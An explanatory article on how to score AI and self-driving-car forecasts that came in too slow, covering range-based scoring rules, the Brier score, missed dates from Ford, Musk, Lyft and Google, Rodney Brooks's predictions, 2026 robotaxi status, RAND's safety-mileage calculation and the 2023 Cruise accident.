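# AI forecasts and trend assumptions that proved too fast

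## How to tell that a forecast came in slow

Forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI) often name a date by which a machine will do some task, and some of those dates have passed with the task undone. For example, on 16 August 2016 the carmaker Ford said it intended to have a high-volume, fully autonomous vehicle in commercial operation in 2021, in a ride-hailing or ride-sharing service, according to the press release that Cheers and Gears (2016) reposted. Korosec (2016), in *Ford Is Planning To Mass Produce Self-Driving Taxis By 2021*, reported that the car would have no steering wheel or pedals. It would drive itself only under some conditions, for example inside one part of a city.

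2021 ended without such a service. Argo AI, the autonomous-vehicle company backed by Ford and Volkswagen, shut down in October 2022 (Fortune, 2022). Ford's chief executive said that "profitable, fully autonomous vehicles at scale are a long way off". Ford lost $2.7 billion on its Argo investment, which, according to Electrek (2022), pushed the company to a net loss of $827 million for the quarter. Ford (2022) said on its earnings call that several hundred Argo staff would now work on BlueCruise, its driver-assistance system.

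Ford's case is easy to judge because the company named one year, one kind of vehicle and one way of selling it. Many AI forecasts are less specific. They also take different forms, including companies' product announcements, researchers' survey answers, dated predictions by individual scientists, and analysts' models that turn assumed growth rates into arrival dates. Many people who follow the field believe that when these forecasts are wrong, they usually underestimate progress. Testing that belief requires a fixed rule for deciding whether a forecast missed and in which direction.

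### Ranges and misses

A forecaster's stated range is the span of dates or values that the forecaster gave. It usually runs from the 10% point, the date by which the forecaster gives the event one chance in ten of having happened, to the 90% point. Four terms follow from it:

- A slow miss is an outcome that came later, or stood lower, than the slow end of the stated range.
- A fast miss is an outcome that came earlier, or stood higher, than the fast end.
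- An event is late against the median when the 50% date has passed but the range has not run out. This is not a slow miss.
- A forecast is open as long as the event has not happened and the range still has time to run.

"Slow" and "fast" here describe the outcome. A slow miss therefore comes from a forecaster who expected progress to be faster than it was.

In 2016, Ford's executives also told Korosec that private ownership of self-driving cars was more likely "towards the end of the next decade", which means the late 2020s. A reader in 2026 may think this unlikely, but it does not yet count as a miss.

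### Four forms of forecast

On 1 January 2018 the roboticist Rodney Brooks published a long list of predictions running to 2050, with a label on each date. "BY" sets a deadline, while "NET", for "no earlier than", only rules out the years before the date. Some predictions have both, which gives a window. For example, Brooks expected a major city to ban human-driven cars from a sizeable area no earlier than 2027 and by 2031. That forecast would be a fast miss if the first such ban came in 2026 and a slow miss if it came in 2033.

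A NET date gives only the earliest time an event is expected, so on its own it can be wrong only if the event comes sooner. Brooks's 2020 scoring rules mostly reflect this. He marks himself too pessimistic if the event comes before a NET date, and too optimistic if a BY date passes without it. He makes one exception, for NET dates that prove far too early. If the event still hasn't happened years later, he may change the prediction from green, which means exactly right, to a paler shade of the blue he uses for too optimistic.

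A forecast that gives only a "no earlier than" (NET) date can't be marked wrong when the event comes late, however late it is. This limits how much a good record of NET dates can prove. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, written in mid-2026, Brooks calls his own dates for people on Mars "wildly optimistic". He still expects to mark them as not wrong, because he framed them as NET 2032 and NET 2036.

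Forecasts are most informative when they give years for several probabilities, though the outcome can come earlier or later than any of those years. Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked several groups of experts for the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of high-level machine intelligence (broadly, machines able to do most human jobs). *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025) reports median answers of 2022, 2040 and 2075 across all groups. The passing of 2022 doesn't show whether the forecast was too fast, because the typical respondent saw only a 10% chance of arrival by then.

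A survey forecast is much less useful when someone quotes only the middle year. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) reanalyses a 2023 survey of AI researchers and puts the chance of automating all tasks or occupations at 20% by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. Adamczewski recommends giving the 20% and 80% dates rather than the 50% date.

The median forecast also depends on how the question is worded. The survey asked some researchers how many years it would take to reach a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, and their median answer was 20 years. Others, asked for a probability instead, put the chance at 30% after 20 years and 50% only after 40. An event that arrived after 30 years would be late by the first group's forecast and early by the second's. A verdict of "late against the median" is therefore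 weak when it rests on one version of a question.

A single date is the most common form of forecast in public statements and the hardest to score. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, a collection of public predictions about human-level AI, treats "AI will arrive in about 2045" as a claim that AI becomes more likely than not in 2045. It treats "AI will not be here by 2080" only as a lower bound. The researchers Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala had earlier used a different rule to turn every statement into a "median" date. The difference in interpretation alone moved the middle date of the same edited set of predictions from 2030 under their rule to 2037 under AI Impacts' reading of when AI becomes more likely than not.

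A fair treatment follows the forecaster's wording:

- "By 2021" and "in 2021" have a slow end, the last day of the year, and an outcome after it is a slow miss.
- "About 2045" is a median without a range, so an outcome after it is late against the median and cannot be called a slow miss.

By this rule Ford's 2021 date was a slow miss. It is weaker evidence of poor judgement than a missed 90% point would be, because Ford announced a goal without saying how sure it was of meeting it. Single dates also come from people who volunteer predictions in public. AI Impacts found that such statements tend to name dates roughly a decade earlier than surveys of similar people, though only about half of the surveys it compared showed the gap.

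The single date given for a forecast is sometimes its most likely year rather than its median. For *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of rapid AI progress, the forecasters' most likely year was 2027. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* objects that newspapers treated 2027 as a date the forecasters were confident of, and that reporters then compared it with later median dates. When a forecast has a long tail of late dates, the most likely year falls before the median, so comparing the two can show a delay even when the forecaster's view has not changed.

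### What counts as arrival

A forecast also needs an event that people can recognise when it happens. "Arrival" can mean at least three things: a demonstration that worked once, a service that customers can buy, or wide use by a large share of people.

Decades can pass between a technology's first demonstration and its wide deployment. In 1987 Ernst Dickmanns and his team in Munich had a van drive itself, with people on board, for 20 kilometres on a public freeway at 90 kilometres an hour. Brooks, in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, recalls hearing a talk about it that year. He first rode in a Google self-driving car in 2012. In 2026 he rode with Waymo, the company that grew out of Google's project, and put its licensed fleet in San Francisco at about 4,000 vehicles, a tiny fraction of the cars in the city.

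Suppose someone predicted in 2015 that self-driving cars would arrive by the end of 2025. If "arrive" means a demonstration, that happened before the forecaster made the prediction. If it means a service, the prediction was right, because Waymo was carrying paying passengers in five US cities by the end of 2025. If it means wide use, the prediction was too early. A defender and a critic of the forecaster could both cite true facts, because they would be disagreeing about the meaning of "arrive".

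Even when a term is used in only one sense, people can disagree about whether it applies. Brooks had predicted that a driverless taxi service with free choice of pick-up and drop-off points would arrive no earlier than 2032. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) accepts that Waymo's San Francisco service looks and feels like one, eight years before that date. He does not count this as a plain failure of his forecast, because remote staff help the cars when they get stuck. His objection is partly reasonable, since "driverless" in 2018 meant that no person would be giving the car instructions. But he is judging his own forecast, and a passenger would probably call the service driverless.

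The remedy is to give each meaning of a forecast its own date. For a robot that can get around almost any US home, Brooks predicted a laboratory demonstration no earlier than 2026, an expensive product no earlier than 2030 and an affordable one no earlier than 2035. Ford's announcement was also fairly exact. It specified "commercial operation" and "high-volume", so a working test car would not have been enough.

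Technical readiness does not determine when a technology will be widely used. Brooks cites IPv6, an internet addressing system that engineers had defined by 1996. At one point they aimed for a full switch by 2012, but in 2014 the older system still carried 99% of traffic. There was no technical obstacle to switching.

### Trend inputs and simulated dates

Some forecasters calculate a date instead of judging it directly. They start from trend inputs, which are assumed rates of change, such as how fast computing gets cheaper. If a task needs computing to become 1,000 times cheaper, the price must halve about ten times, which takes about 20 years at one halving every two years and 30 years at one every three. Since nobody knows the true rate, modellers often use a Monte Carlo model, which draws a random value from the range set for each input, calculates the arrival date, and repeats this thousands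 of times. The 10% point is the date by which a tenth of the runs have reached the event, and the 50% and 90% points are found the same way. The resulting range of dates can be wide and still be wrong, because it reflects only the rates the modeller allowed. A trend input can also be a slow miss, if the real rate falls below the low end of its range.

### Calibration and the Brier score

Calibration is agreement between the probabilities a forecaster states and how often the events happen. Of all the events to which a calibrated forecaster gives 10%, about one in ten happens. The Brier score measures accuracy with one number. For each event, take the stated probability, subtract 1 if the event happened or 0 if it did not, and square the result. The score is the average:

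Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p − o)²

Here N is the number of forecasts, p the stated probability and o the outcome. Say a forecaster gives three events chances of 90%, 50% and 10%, and only the first happens. The squared errors are 0.01, 0.25 and 0.01, and the score is their average, 0.09. A perfect score is 0, and someone who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25.

The Brier score doesn't show whether a forecaster expected too much progress or too little. A forecaster who gave 80% to an advance that didn't happen has a squared error of 0.64, and so does one who gave 20% to an advance that did. Finding a bias in either direction requires counting slow and fast misses separately.

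### A forecast made in 2016

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) describes a 2016 survey answered by 352 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. Some of them estimated when AI would be able to transcribe human speech, one of the survey's 32 milestones. The median estimates were 5 years for a 10% chance, 10 years for 50% and 20 years for 90%, according to the tables in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022). In the table below, only those numbers are real, and they are applied to a hypothetical event that has still not happened as the years pass.

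| If it has not happened by the end of | Chance the forecaster gave to arrival by then | Verdict | Chance of arrival by 2036 that the forecast still implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 10% | Open, no miss | 89% |
| 2026 | 50% | Open, late against the median | 80% |
| 2036 | 90% | Slow miss | none left to state |

The last column is calculated from the forecaster's own figures. If the event has not happened by the end of 2026, 50 percentage points of the original probability remain. Of these, 40 fall before the end of 2036, which gives a 40/50, or 80%, chance of the event by then. A forecaster who still holds the original view should therefore expect the event within ten years, but with 80% confidence, down from the 90% given in 2016 for the same date.

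If the event hasn't happened by 2021, that barely tests the forecast, because the forecaster gave it only a 10% chance of happening by then. If it still hasn't happened by 2026, the forecaster has missed on an event given a 50% chance. One such miss doesn't suggest that the forecaster expected too much, but it would suggest that forecasters had done so if most of a large set of events came later than their median dates.

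By 2036 there is a slow miss, but a single one proves little, because a calibrated forecaster will have one in every ten forecasts. Ten independent forecasts of this kind would produce three or more slow misses by chance about 7% of the time. But forecasts about related tasks are seldom independent. If progress in robotics stalls, many robot forecasts fail together, so ten misses may all come from the same mistake.

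The group's range can also hide large differences between its members' ranges. Only 17 researchers answered this version of the speech question, and their 90% dates ran from 5 years to 50. If the milestone had not been reached, the most confident researcher's forecast would have counted as a slow miss at the end of 2021, while the most cautious researcher's would stay open until 2066. The scoring date also affects which kind of error appears more common, because a fast miss on the median forecast would have shown by 2021, while a slow miss cannot show before the end of 2036.

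## Dates given for self-driving cars, and the outcomes

Many forecasts about self-driving cars, including Ford's plan for a driverless taxi in 2021, named dates between 2017 and 2021, so enough time has passed to score them. Whether they came true depends on what counts as a driverless service. A reasonable minimum is that members of the public can pay for a ride with nobody from the company in the car. This standard excludes taxis with a safety monitor in the front seat but includes those that get advice from remote staff when stuck, although Rodney Brooks disputes counting the latter.

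### Driverless services in late 2026

Waymo runs by far the largest driverless service in the United States. In October 2026 it was operating in 15 metropolitan areas and completing more than 500,000 paid rides a week, according to UA.News' *Waymo to expand US robotaxi areas by nearly 250 square miles*, up from about 50,000 a week in May 2024, according to UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities*. Brooks counted five cities at the end of 2025, so the number of places served roughly tripled in a year. City totals are approximate, however. When Waymo opened in Denver, San Diego and Tampa at the start of September, Compton (2026), in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*, counted 14 cities in total, while Herger (2026), in *4 Million Trips Per Month?*, counted 13 metropolitan areas.

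Waymo does not disclose its exact fleet sizes, but California's regulator publishes data on rides in the state. Using these data, *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports 1.53 million driverless rides in September 2026, 50% more than a year earlier. The cars drove 33.3 million miles in California from July to September, nearly half of them without a passenger.

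Waymo's service still has gaps. In November 2026 California barred its cars from the state's freeways after three of them drove into an active construction zone and another tried to get around police cars that were slowing traffic. Waymo then suspended paid freeway trips in every market that had them, as the Bulgarian newspaper Сега reported in *Waymo спря безпилотните таксита след инциденти* (2026).

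Tesla started a limited robotaxi service in Austin on 22 June 2025, with a safety monitor in the front passenger seat. The first cars without a monitor joined it in January 2026. By November 2026 Tesla was running cars with no employee on board in eight metropolitan areas of Texas and Florida, while its San Francisco Bay Area service still had a safety driver in every car. The fleet is small, with 811 Tesla vehicles listed in Texas records in October as authorised for driverless operation. By then, Tesla's robotaxis had driven about 3.3 million unsupervised miles, a tenth of what Waymo's cars covered in California in one quarter.

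Zoox, which Amazon owns, was still giving free rides in small parts of Las Vegas and San Francisco at the start of 2026. It began charging in Las Vegas in August.

The date self-driving cars arrived depends on whether arrival means a demonstration, a driverless taxi service, or wide use. Demonstrations took place decades ago. Driverless taxis were operating in a major city, San Francisco, by 2023, after Waymo had opened a smaller service near Phoenix. Self-driving cars have not come into wide use anywhere in the United States.

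### Ten forecasts

| Speaker and date | Forecast | Window | Sense of arrival | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sergey Brin, Google, September 2012 | People will be able to "experience this" within a number of years one can "count on one hand" | By September 2017 (date only) | Service | Slow miss, by about six years |
| Ford, August 2016 | High-volume driverless vehicle in a ride-hailing or ride-sharing service | In 2021 (date only) | Service | Slow miss; its partner Argo AI closed in 2022 |
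| John Zimmer, Lyft, September 2016 | Autonomous cars provide most Lyft rides | By September 2021 (date only) | Wide use | Slow miss, by five years so far |
| Zimmer, September 2016 | Private car ownership all but ends in major US cities | By 2025 (date only) | Wide use | Slow miss |
| Several carmakers, October 2016 | Driverless cars could be ready for sale | October 2019 to October 2021 (range) | Service | Slow miss, by more than four years |
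| Elon Musk, Tesla, October 2016 | A Tesla drives itself from Los Angeles to New York | By the end of 2017 (date only) | Demonstration | Slow miss |
| Musk, February 2018 | A coast-to-coast drive | May to August 2018 (range) | Demonstration | Slow miss |
| Waymo, March 2018 | "Up to 20,000" Jaguars, serving a potential million trips a day | First two years of production, with no minimum | Wide use | Far below the figure, but not strictly a miss |
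| Musk, April 2019 | Tesla robotaxis operate in some places | By the end of 2020 (date only) | Service | Slow miss, by five years |
| Musk, April 2019 | More than a million robotaxis on the road | April to July 2020, or the end of 2020 at the latest (range) | Wide use | Slow miss, by nearly six years so far |

Only three of the ten forecasts include a range of dates, and none includes a probability. A person who says "by 2021" may mean near certainty or an even chance, so it is hard to know how surprised the speakers should have been by the outcomes.

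Brin's forecast is the hardest to classify. He spoke at Google on 25 September 2012, when California's governor signed a bill to allow tests of self-driving cars on public roads. Mountain View Voice (2012) reported his forecast that a broad group of Google employees would try the cars within a year and the general public would get the technology "several years after that". Brin also said that people could count on one hand the years before they would "experience this". "Several" could mean three years or eight, so the forecast for the general public has no clear latest date, but the count on one hand implies a limit of five years.

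It is also unclear what Brin meant people would experience. If a ride in a test car is enough, the forecast had already come true, because the governor had arrived at the ceremony in one of Google's cars. Consumer Watchdog's *Jerry Brown Signs Driverless Car Bill* reported the same remark as a forecast of when the technology would become "widely available", which still hasn't happened nine years after the forecast's last date. The fairest of the three readings is a service open to the public, because Brin had just been speaking about the general public. On that reading, he was about six years late going by the San Francisco date, and less if the Phoenix service counts.

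The carmakers' forecast was for a car that a private customer could buy, so success in the taxi business should not count towards it. SupplyChainBrain's *Tesla Challenges Regulators to Catch up to Driverless Car Technology* (2016) reported that they expected such a car in three to five years. In 2026 Tesla still sold its most advanced driving software to private owners as a "supervised" product. According to Brooks, "self-driving car" originally meant a family car that drives itself, and the term was applied to taxi services only later.

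### Forecasts of wide use

Zimmer, Lyft's co-founder and president, made the boldest forecasts of the group. In an essay reprinted as *Lyft Co-Founder*, Zimmer wrote that a fully autonomous fleet would provide the majority of Lyft rides across the country within five years. Engadget's *Lyft expects self-driving cars to handle most rides in 5 years* (2016) adds the stages that he expected on the way:

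- cars on fixed routes as early as 2017
- cars on changeable routes, at under 25 miles an hour, as soon as 2018
- all Lyft rides in self-driving cars within ten years, which means by September 2026.

The optimism had some basis. Krisher (2016) reported in *Exec* that Lyft was testing cars in San Francisco and Phoenix with General Motors, and that Uber was starting to carry passengers in Pittsburgh. But these were tests, and Zimmer was forecasting that autonomous cars would take over most of a national business. In January 2021, eight months before his five-year deadline, Waymo's official fleet had only 600 vehicles. Both deadlines have passed, and human drivers still provide most of Lyft's rides.

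Zimmer's date was many years too early, but he correctly predicted that companies would run self-driving cars as fleets. He disagreed with Musk, who expected owners to rent out their cars to strangers. All the driverless taxis in service in 2026 belong to fleets.

In March 2018, Waymo forecast "up to 20,000" Jaguars in the first two years of production, and two months later it added "up to 62,000" Chrysler minivans. Fix Oahu's *Updated Reality for Autonomous Vehicles* (2021) quotes the Financial Times, which found little sign in January 2021 that Waymo had ordered any of these vehicles. "Up to" sets only a maximum, so even a fleet of zero would be consistent with the wording. But as a guide for investors or city planners, the forecast was badly wrong. At 500,000 paid rides a week, Waymo completes about 71,000 a day, or 7% of the million daily trips it described eight years earlier.

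Other hopes were too vague to score. Chris Urmson, who once led Google's self-driving car project, had hoped that driverless cars would be so plentiful by 2020 that his son would not need a licence. Brooks cites another writer's article for this. Urmson's personal hope suggests that people who knew the technology well shared the timetable that companies gave in public.

### The dates Musk gave

In October 2016 Musk said that every car Tesla was building had the hardware to drive with no human at all, and that one could cross the country on its own by the end of 2017 (Fehrenbacher, 2016). The date was a stated goal, like Ford's, and Business Insider's *Elon Musk* (2016) quotes Musk as feeling "pretty good" about it. In February 2018, however, he gave an estimate with an upper limit for the same trip: "three months, six months at the outside". Tesla did not make the drive within six months.

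His best-known forecast came at an investor event in April 2019. Inverse's *Tesla Autonomy Day* gives the statement at length. Musk expected more than a million robotaxis on the road in a year, perhaps a year and three months, "but next year for sure". He also set out three steps:

1. The software would have all its features by the end of 2019.
2. By the second quarter of 2020 Tesla would be confident that people in the car need not touch the wheel or look out of the window.
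3. Regulators would start to approve this, at least in some places, by the end of 2020.

News reports differed on what Musk had promised. CBS News' *Elon Musk predicts Tesla will have "robotaxis" on the road next year* described a working fleet that owners could join through an app. Fortune (2019) took the promise to mean a million cars with the technology ready by mid-2020, which Tesla would switch on later that year. Tesla did not meet even this second, easier target. It released a first test version of the software only in October 2020, to a small group of drivers who had to supervise it.

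Tesla met the less extreme forecast, of some robotaxis in some places, in January 2026, five years late, or in June 2025 if cars with a human monitor in the passenger seat count. It is still far from a million robotaxis. The Texas list has 811 vehicles, less than a thousandth of that number. Some observers said at the time that a million was impossible. Kai-Fu Lee, an investor in Chinese AI companies, offered to eat the cars if a million of them were functioning as robotaxis in 2020, and Brooks agreed to join him.

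The timeline in Inverse also shows how Musk's date for full autonomy moved. In June 2015 he gave June 2018. In December 2015 he said it was about two years away, and he said the same in April 2017. In November 2018 he expected it the following year, and in April 2019 he expected it by mid-2020. The expected date had slipped by two years in a little under four. Extending that pattern would have put full autonomy in about 2021, which was more than four years too early for a Tesla taxi with nobody supervising it.

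Musk's statements should not count as five or six independent examples of AI forecasts running too fast. He held much the same view of one company's technology throughout, so he was very unlikely to be wrong about one date and right about the next. A list of all his missed dates would therefore mostly repeat the same evidence.

Musk's more recent forecasts cover shorter periods and have missed by less. In 2025 he wanted robotaxis in Phoenix, San Francisco, Miami, Las Vegas, Dallas and Houston by the end of that year. Driverless service opened in Dallas and Houston in April 2026 and in Miami in July, between three and a half and six months late. By November 2026 it had not started in Phoenix, San Francisco or Las Vegas. In January 2026 Musk expected fully autonomous vehicles in between a quarter and half of the United States by 31 December. By November the service operated in eight metropolitan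 areas in two states, which is far short of that forecast.

### Other forecasts from the same years

The ten forecasts in the table are famous partly because they failed, so they may make the period's forecasts look worse than they were. In March 2017 Brooks compiled a larger set, a graphic of public predictions by industry executives about when driverless cars would arrive. *My Early Experience with Self Driving Cars* (Brooks 2023) reproduces the graphic with updates. By January 2026, 18 of its 20 predictions had come due, and Brooks found that none had been fulfilled on time or since.

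The sample is not neutral. Brooks assembled the graphic as a sceptic and uses it to show how strong the hype was. He also does not count Waymo's service as fully self-driving. Someone who did might find that some of the 18 events have now happened, even if late.

More cautious forecasts have received less attention. In November 2018 MishTalk (2018), an economics blog, quoted an article predicting that a resident of a major city would probably be able to hail some kind of automatic car ride in less than a decade. The blogger considered this too slow and predicted two to three years for most major cities. That period ended in November 2021 without the blogger's forecast coming true. The article's forecast has two years left, and it is already correct for residents of San Francisco, Los Angeles or Phoenix.

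### Brooks's predictions of January 2018

Brooks published his own dates in response to this optimism. In the opening of *My Dated Predictions* (Brooks, 2018), he wrote that people tend to underestimate how long a new technology takes to spread after someone has shown that it works. His labels are "no earlier than" (NET), "by", and "not in my lifetime" (NIML), which means not before 2050, the year that begins just after his 95th birthday. He reviews the list every January and leaves the original predictions and dates unchanged.

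Brooks's table on cars, which also covers electric and flying cars, has 18 predictions. Fourteen have only a "no earlier than" (NET) date, three are marked "not in my lifetime" (NIML), and one, the ban on human-driven cars in part of a major city, has both a NET date and a "by" date. The other 17 can therefore be clearly wrong only if progress is faster than Brooks expected.

Brooks nevertheless wrote in January 2026 that he had been "a little too optimistic" overall, though his predictions had held up "pretty well". For example, he had predicted that the first freeway lane reserved for driverless cars that communicate and drive close together at high speed would come no earlier than 2024. When that year began, he knew of no plans anywhere to build the infrastructure for one. He also expected electric cars to reach 30% of US car sales no earlier than 2027, and their share in 2025 was below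 8.5%.

His record on driverless taxis is less secure, and it depends on how one treats remote help.

| Brooks's prediction | Date | If remote help disqualifies a service | If it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| First driverless taxi service in a major US city, with fixed pick-up points and limits on weather and hours | NET 2021 | Has not happened, not wrong | Reached San Francisco by 2023, not wrong |
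| Such services in 10 major US cities | NET 2025 | Has not happened, not wrong | Happened in 2026, not wrong |
| Such services in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | NET 2028 | Has not happened, open | Has not happened, open |
| Taxi service with free choice of pick-up and drop-off points in a major US city | NET 2032 | Has not happened, open | Fast miss, by about eight years |

Brooks's ten-city prediction also required that people drive the same cars at other times, a condition the table leaves out. A private car that works as a taxi when its owner doesn't need it would meet this condition. Waymo's fleet doesn't, so on a literal reading the event has not happened under either column.

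### Does remote help disqualify a service?

Brooks has good arguments for his strict reading. Companies had promised cars that would need no human instructions, and the cost advantage of such a taxi came from not employing a driver. But Waymo relies on people. Brooks lists customer agents, remote staff who can tell a car to ignore a dark traffic signal or turn left instead of right, and gig workers who close doors that passengers left open.

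The second argument is that remote help is sometimes essential. During a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, Waymo's cars passed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals and sent remote staff a surge of requests to confirm what to do. The staff fell behind, and stopped cars blocked intersections across the city.

However, help appears to be much rarer than Brooks assumed. He wrote in January 2026 that cars were believed to need it every few miles. According to Hubbard, California's data for July to September 2026 show 161,824 stops at which remote staff helped a car. This is 4.9 per 1,000 miles, or roughly one every 200 miles. Because the figure counts only stops, it may leave out advice to cars that were still moving. But the rate could be near one every few miles only if the count missed most of the help.

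Brooks, the best-known sceptic, has also relaxed the definition. In mid-2026 he decided that services with remote operators would count towards his 50-city prediction, because the world had "changed out from under" him, although services with a safety driver in a front seat still would not. This was generous, since it made the prediction easier to break. But if remote help is acceptable in 50 cities, it is hard to see why it should be unacceptable in one. Applying the new rule to both predictions makes his NET 2032 prediction a fast miss, the only clear one among the driverless taxi forecasts discussed here.

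Brooks was also too quick to mark the 50-city prediction as correct, which he did about 18 months early. He reasoned that Waymo would double to ten cities in 2026 and could not then grow fivefold in 2027. But Waymo had reached 15 metropolitan areas by October, so it would now need to grow a little more than threefold in 2027, about the same rate as in 2026. It may need even less growth, because one metropolitan area can contain several of the 100 biggest cities, as the Bay Area does with San Francisco and San Jose. The prediction will probably still hold, since Brooks knows of no plan by Waymo to expand that fast.

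At the start of 2026, Brooks wrote that Tesla's taxis were "not on a path to becoming a real service". Tesla removed the human safety monitors from some of its cars that month.

Judgments about self-driving forecasts have depended heavily on when people made them. Slashdot's *Rodney Brooks Reviews 5-Year-Old Predictions* reports that in January 2023 Brooks wrote that progress would be slower overall than he had thought five years earlier, and that self-driving taxis were "decades away from profitability". A year later, after authorities had ordered robotaxis off the streets, the Los Angeles Times' *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* (2024) suggested that sceptics might feel "ultimately validated". Four months after that, Waymo was selling about 50,000 rides a week. The forecast about profits is still unresolved and may remain so for some time, since Waymo's cars drive empty for nearly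 half their miles in California.

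## Why driverless service came later than demonstrations suggested

A demonstration shows that a car can complete a route once, usually with someone ready to take over. A driverless taxi must complete almost every trip, and nobody in the car can correct its mistakes. Going from a demonstration to a driverless service takes several steps, and most forecasts from the 2010s allowed little time for them.

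### From a completed route to a service

The first difficulty is that serious mistakes are rare. Suppose a car needs a human driver to take over once every 10,000 miles. It would finish a 20-mile demonstration without help 99.8% of the time, and a 2,800-mile trip across the United States about three times in four. But a fleet that drives 33 million miles in a quarter, as Waymo's does in California, would need a human to take over about 3,300 times. Rare problems are also hard to find in testing. Google's test cars drove about 1.3 million miles from 2009 to 2015, so a problem that occurs once in a million miles would probably have come up only once or twice.

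Companies make driverless service easier to provide by limiting where and when their cars drive. Under the car industry's standard definitions, a vehicle with "high automation" drives itself without human help in certain conditions, while one with "full automation" can go wherever a human driver can. All the driverless taxis now in service have high automation, not full automation. Limiting the conditions made the first services possible, but success in one city doesn't show that the cars can cope with another city's weather or roads.

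Remote assistance handles some of the remaining problems. Waymo describes it as a way for the car to request more information from a human agent about an unusual scene, and says it has been part of the design from the beginning. In California, remote staff help a stopped car about once every 200 miles. If the cars average 20 miles an hour and each stop takes three minutes of an agent's time, one agent could in theory support 200 cars.

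In practice, requests for human help come in bursts. During the December 2025 power cut, checks that Waymo had introduced in its early deployment overwhelmed its staff. Waymo then updated the software so that its cars could act more decisively in a power cut. Brooks expects the rate of human intervention to determine whether driverless taxis make a profit.

A company also needs permits, and California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues separate ones for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and deployment. The California Public Utilities Commission has overlapping authority, according to the San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney statement on DMV suspension of Cruise autonomous vehicles* (2023).

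The last step is to bring down the cost per vehicle. A driverless taxi saves a driver's wages, but its owner still pays for the car, sensors, remote staff, charging and repairs. If half of its miles are empty, each paid mile has to cover the cost of two. Development adds to these costs. General Motors invested more than $10 billion in its robotaxi company, Cruise, from 2016, according to Reuters' *GM to exit loss-making Cruise robotaxi business* (2024). That is over $10 million for each of the 950 cars Cruise had in late 2023. Building one more car would have cost far less, but only a much larger fleet could have earned the investment back.

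### How many miles would prove that a car is safe

In 2016 Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND, calculated how far self-driving cars would have to travel to prove their safety. Their benchmark was the US death rate for 2013, which was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. In the simplest case, the cars cause no deaths at all during the test. The calculation has three steps:

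1. The human death rate per mile is F = 1.09 ÷ 100,000,000, or 0.0000000109. The chance of driving one mile without a death is therefore 1 − F.
2. The chance of driving n miles without a death is (1 − F)ⁿ, if each mile carries the same independent risk.
3. For 95% confidence, a fleet no safer than human drivers should have only a 5% chance of passing the test. Setting (1 − F)ⁿ = 0.05 gives n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − F) = −2.996 ÷ −0.0000000109, or about 275 million miles.

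Human drivers would cause about three deaths over about 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

A fleet of safe cars could easily fail this test. With half the human death rate, it would have only a 22% chance of covering 275 million miles without a death, and with a fifth of the human rate it would have a 55% chance. If one death occurred, the fleet would need about 435 million miles in total to support the same conclusion.

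More ambitious claims need far more driving, as Kalra and Paddock's figures show.

| What the fleet must show with 95% confidence | Miles needed for deaths | Miles needed for reported injuries |
|---|---|---|
| Its rate is no higher than the human rate, if it has no failures | 275 million | 3.9 million |
| Its own rate, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million |
| Its rate is below the human rate, if it is really 20% lower (80% chance of detecting this) | 11 billion | 161 million |

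Driverless Future, a website about autonomous vehicles, argues that the calculation should count fatal crashes instead of deaths, because one crash can kill several people. On its figures of 35,091 deaths in 32,166 crashes, this would raise the result from 275 million miles to about 300 million. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) criticises RAND and two companies for using a bell-curve approximation that is inaccurate when crashes are few. The 275 million figure does not use that approximation. The criticism matters more for a car much safer than human drivers, because its fleet would have very few deaths to count.

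The basic argument is older than self-driving cars. Ladkin (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, points out that aerospace researchers had published similar work almost 25 years earlier.

Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not prove safety before release, and recommended adding simulations, other tests and pilot studies. Waymo was running driverless taxis in San Francisco by 2023, without waiting to complete 275 million miles. A peer-reviewed study published in 2024, which compared its crashes with those of human drivers, covered only 7.1 million miles. The difficulty of proving safety statistically therefore explains why companies and regulators had to make decisions under uncertainty, but not, by itself, why the service came so late.

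### The Cruise accident

On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which ran over her and stopped. The car then tried to pull over while she was underneath and dragged her about 20 feet.

Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise hired, found that the car had tracked the pedestrian correctly before the first collision. According to Cruise, the car's software then wrongly classified its own collision as a side impact, so the car pulled over instead of making an emergency stop. Cruise said a mapping error contributed, because the car did not recognise that it was already in the outermost lane.

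Cruise handled the aftermath badly. By the next morning, more than 100 employees knew about the dragging. Cruise staff tried to show officials a video of it, but connection problems probably interfered in three meetings, and the staff did not mention the dragging aloud. A law firm hired by Cruise found no proof that the staff had meant to mislead anyone. Cruise's written report to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, also left out the dragging. The U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, announced in *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* that Cruise had later admitted to providing a false record with intent to influence the investigation.

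On 24 October 2023, the California DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and deployment. Its *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) gave both the cars' performance and misrepresentation of safety information as grounds. InsideEVs reported that the agency had already asked Cruise to halve its fleet after a collision with a fire truck. Cruise stopped all its driving nationwide and recalled its 950 cars for a software update. Its chief executive left, and nine other people left in December.

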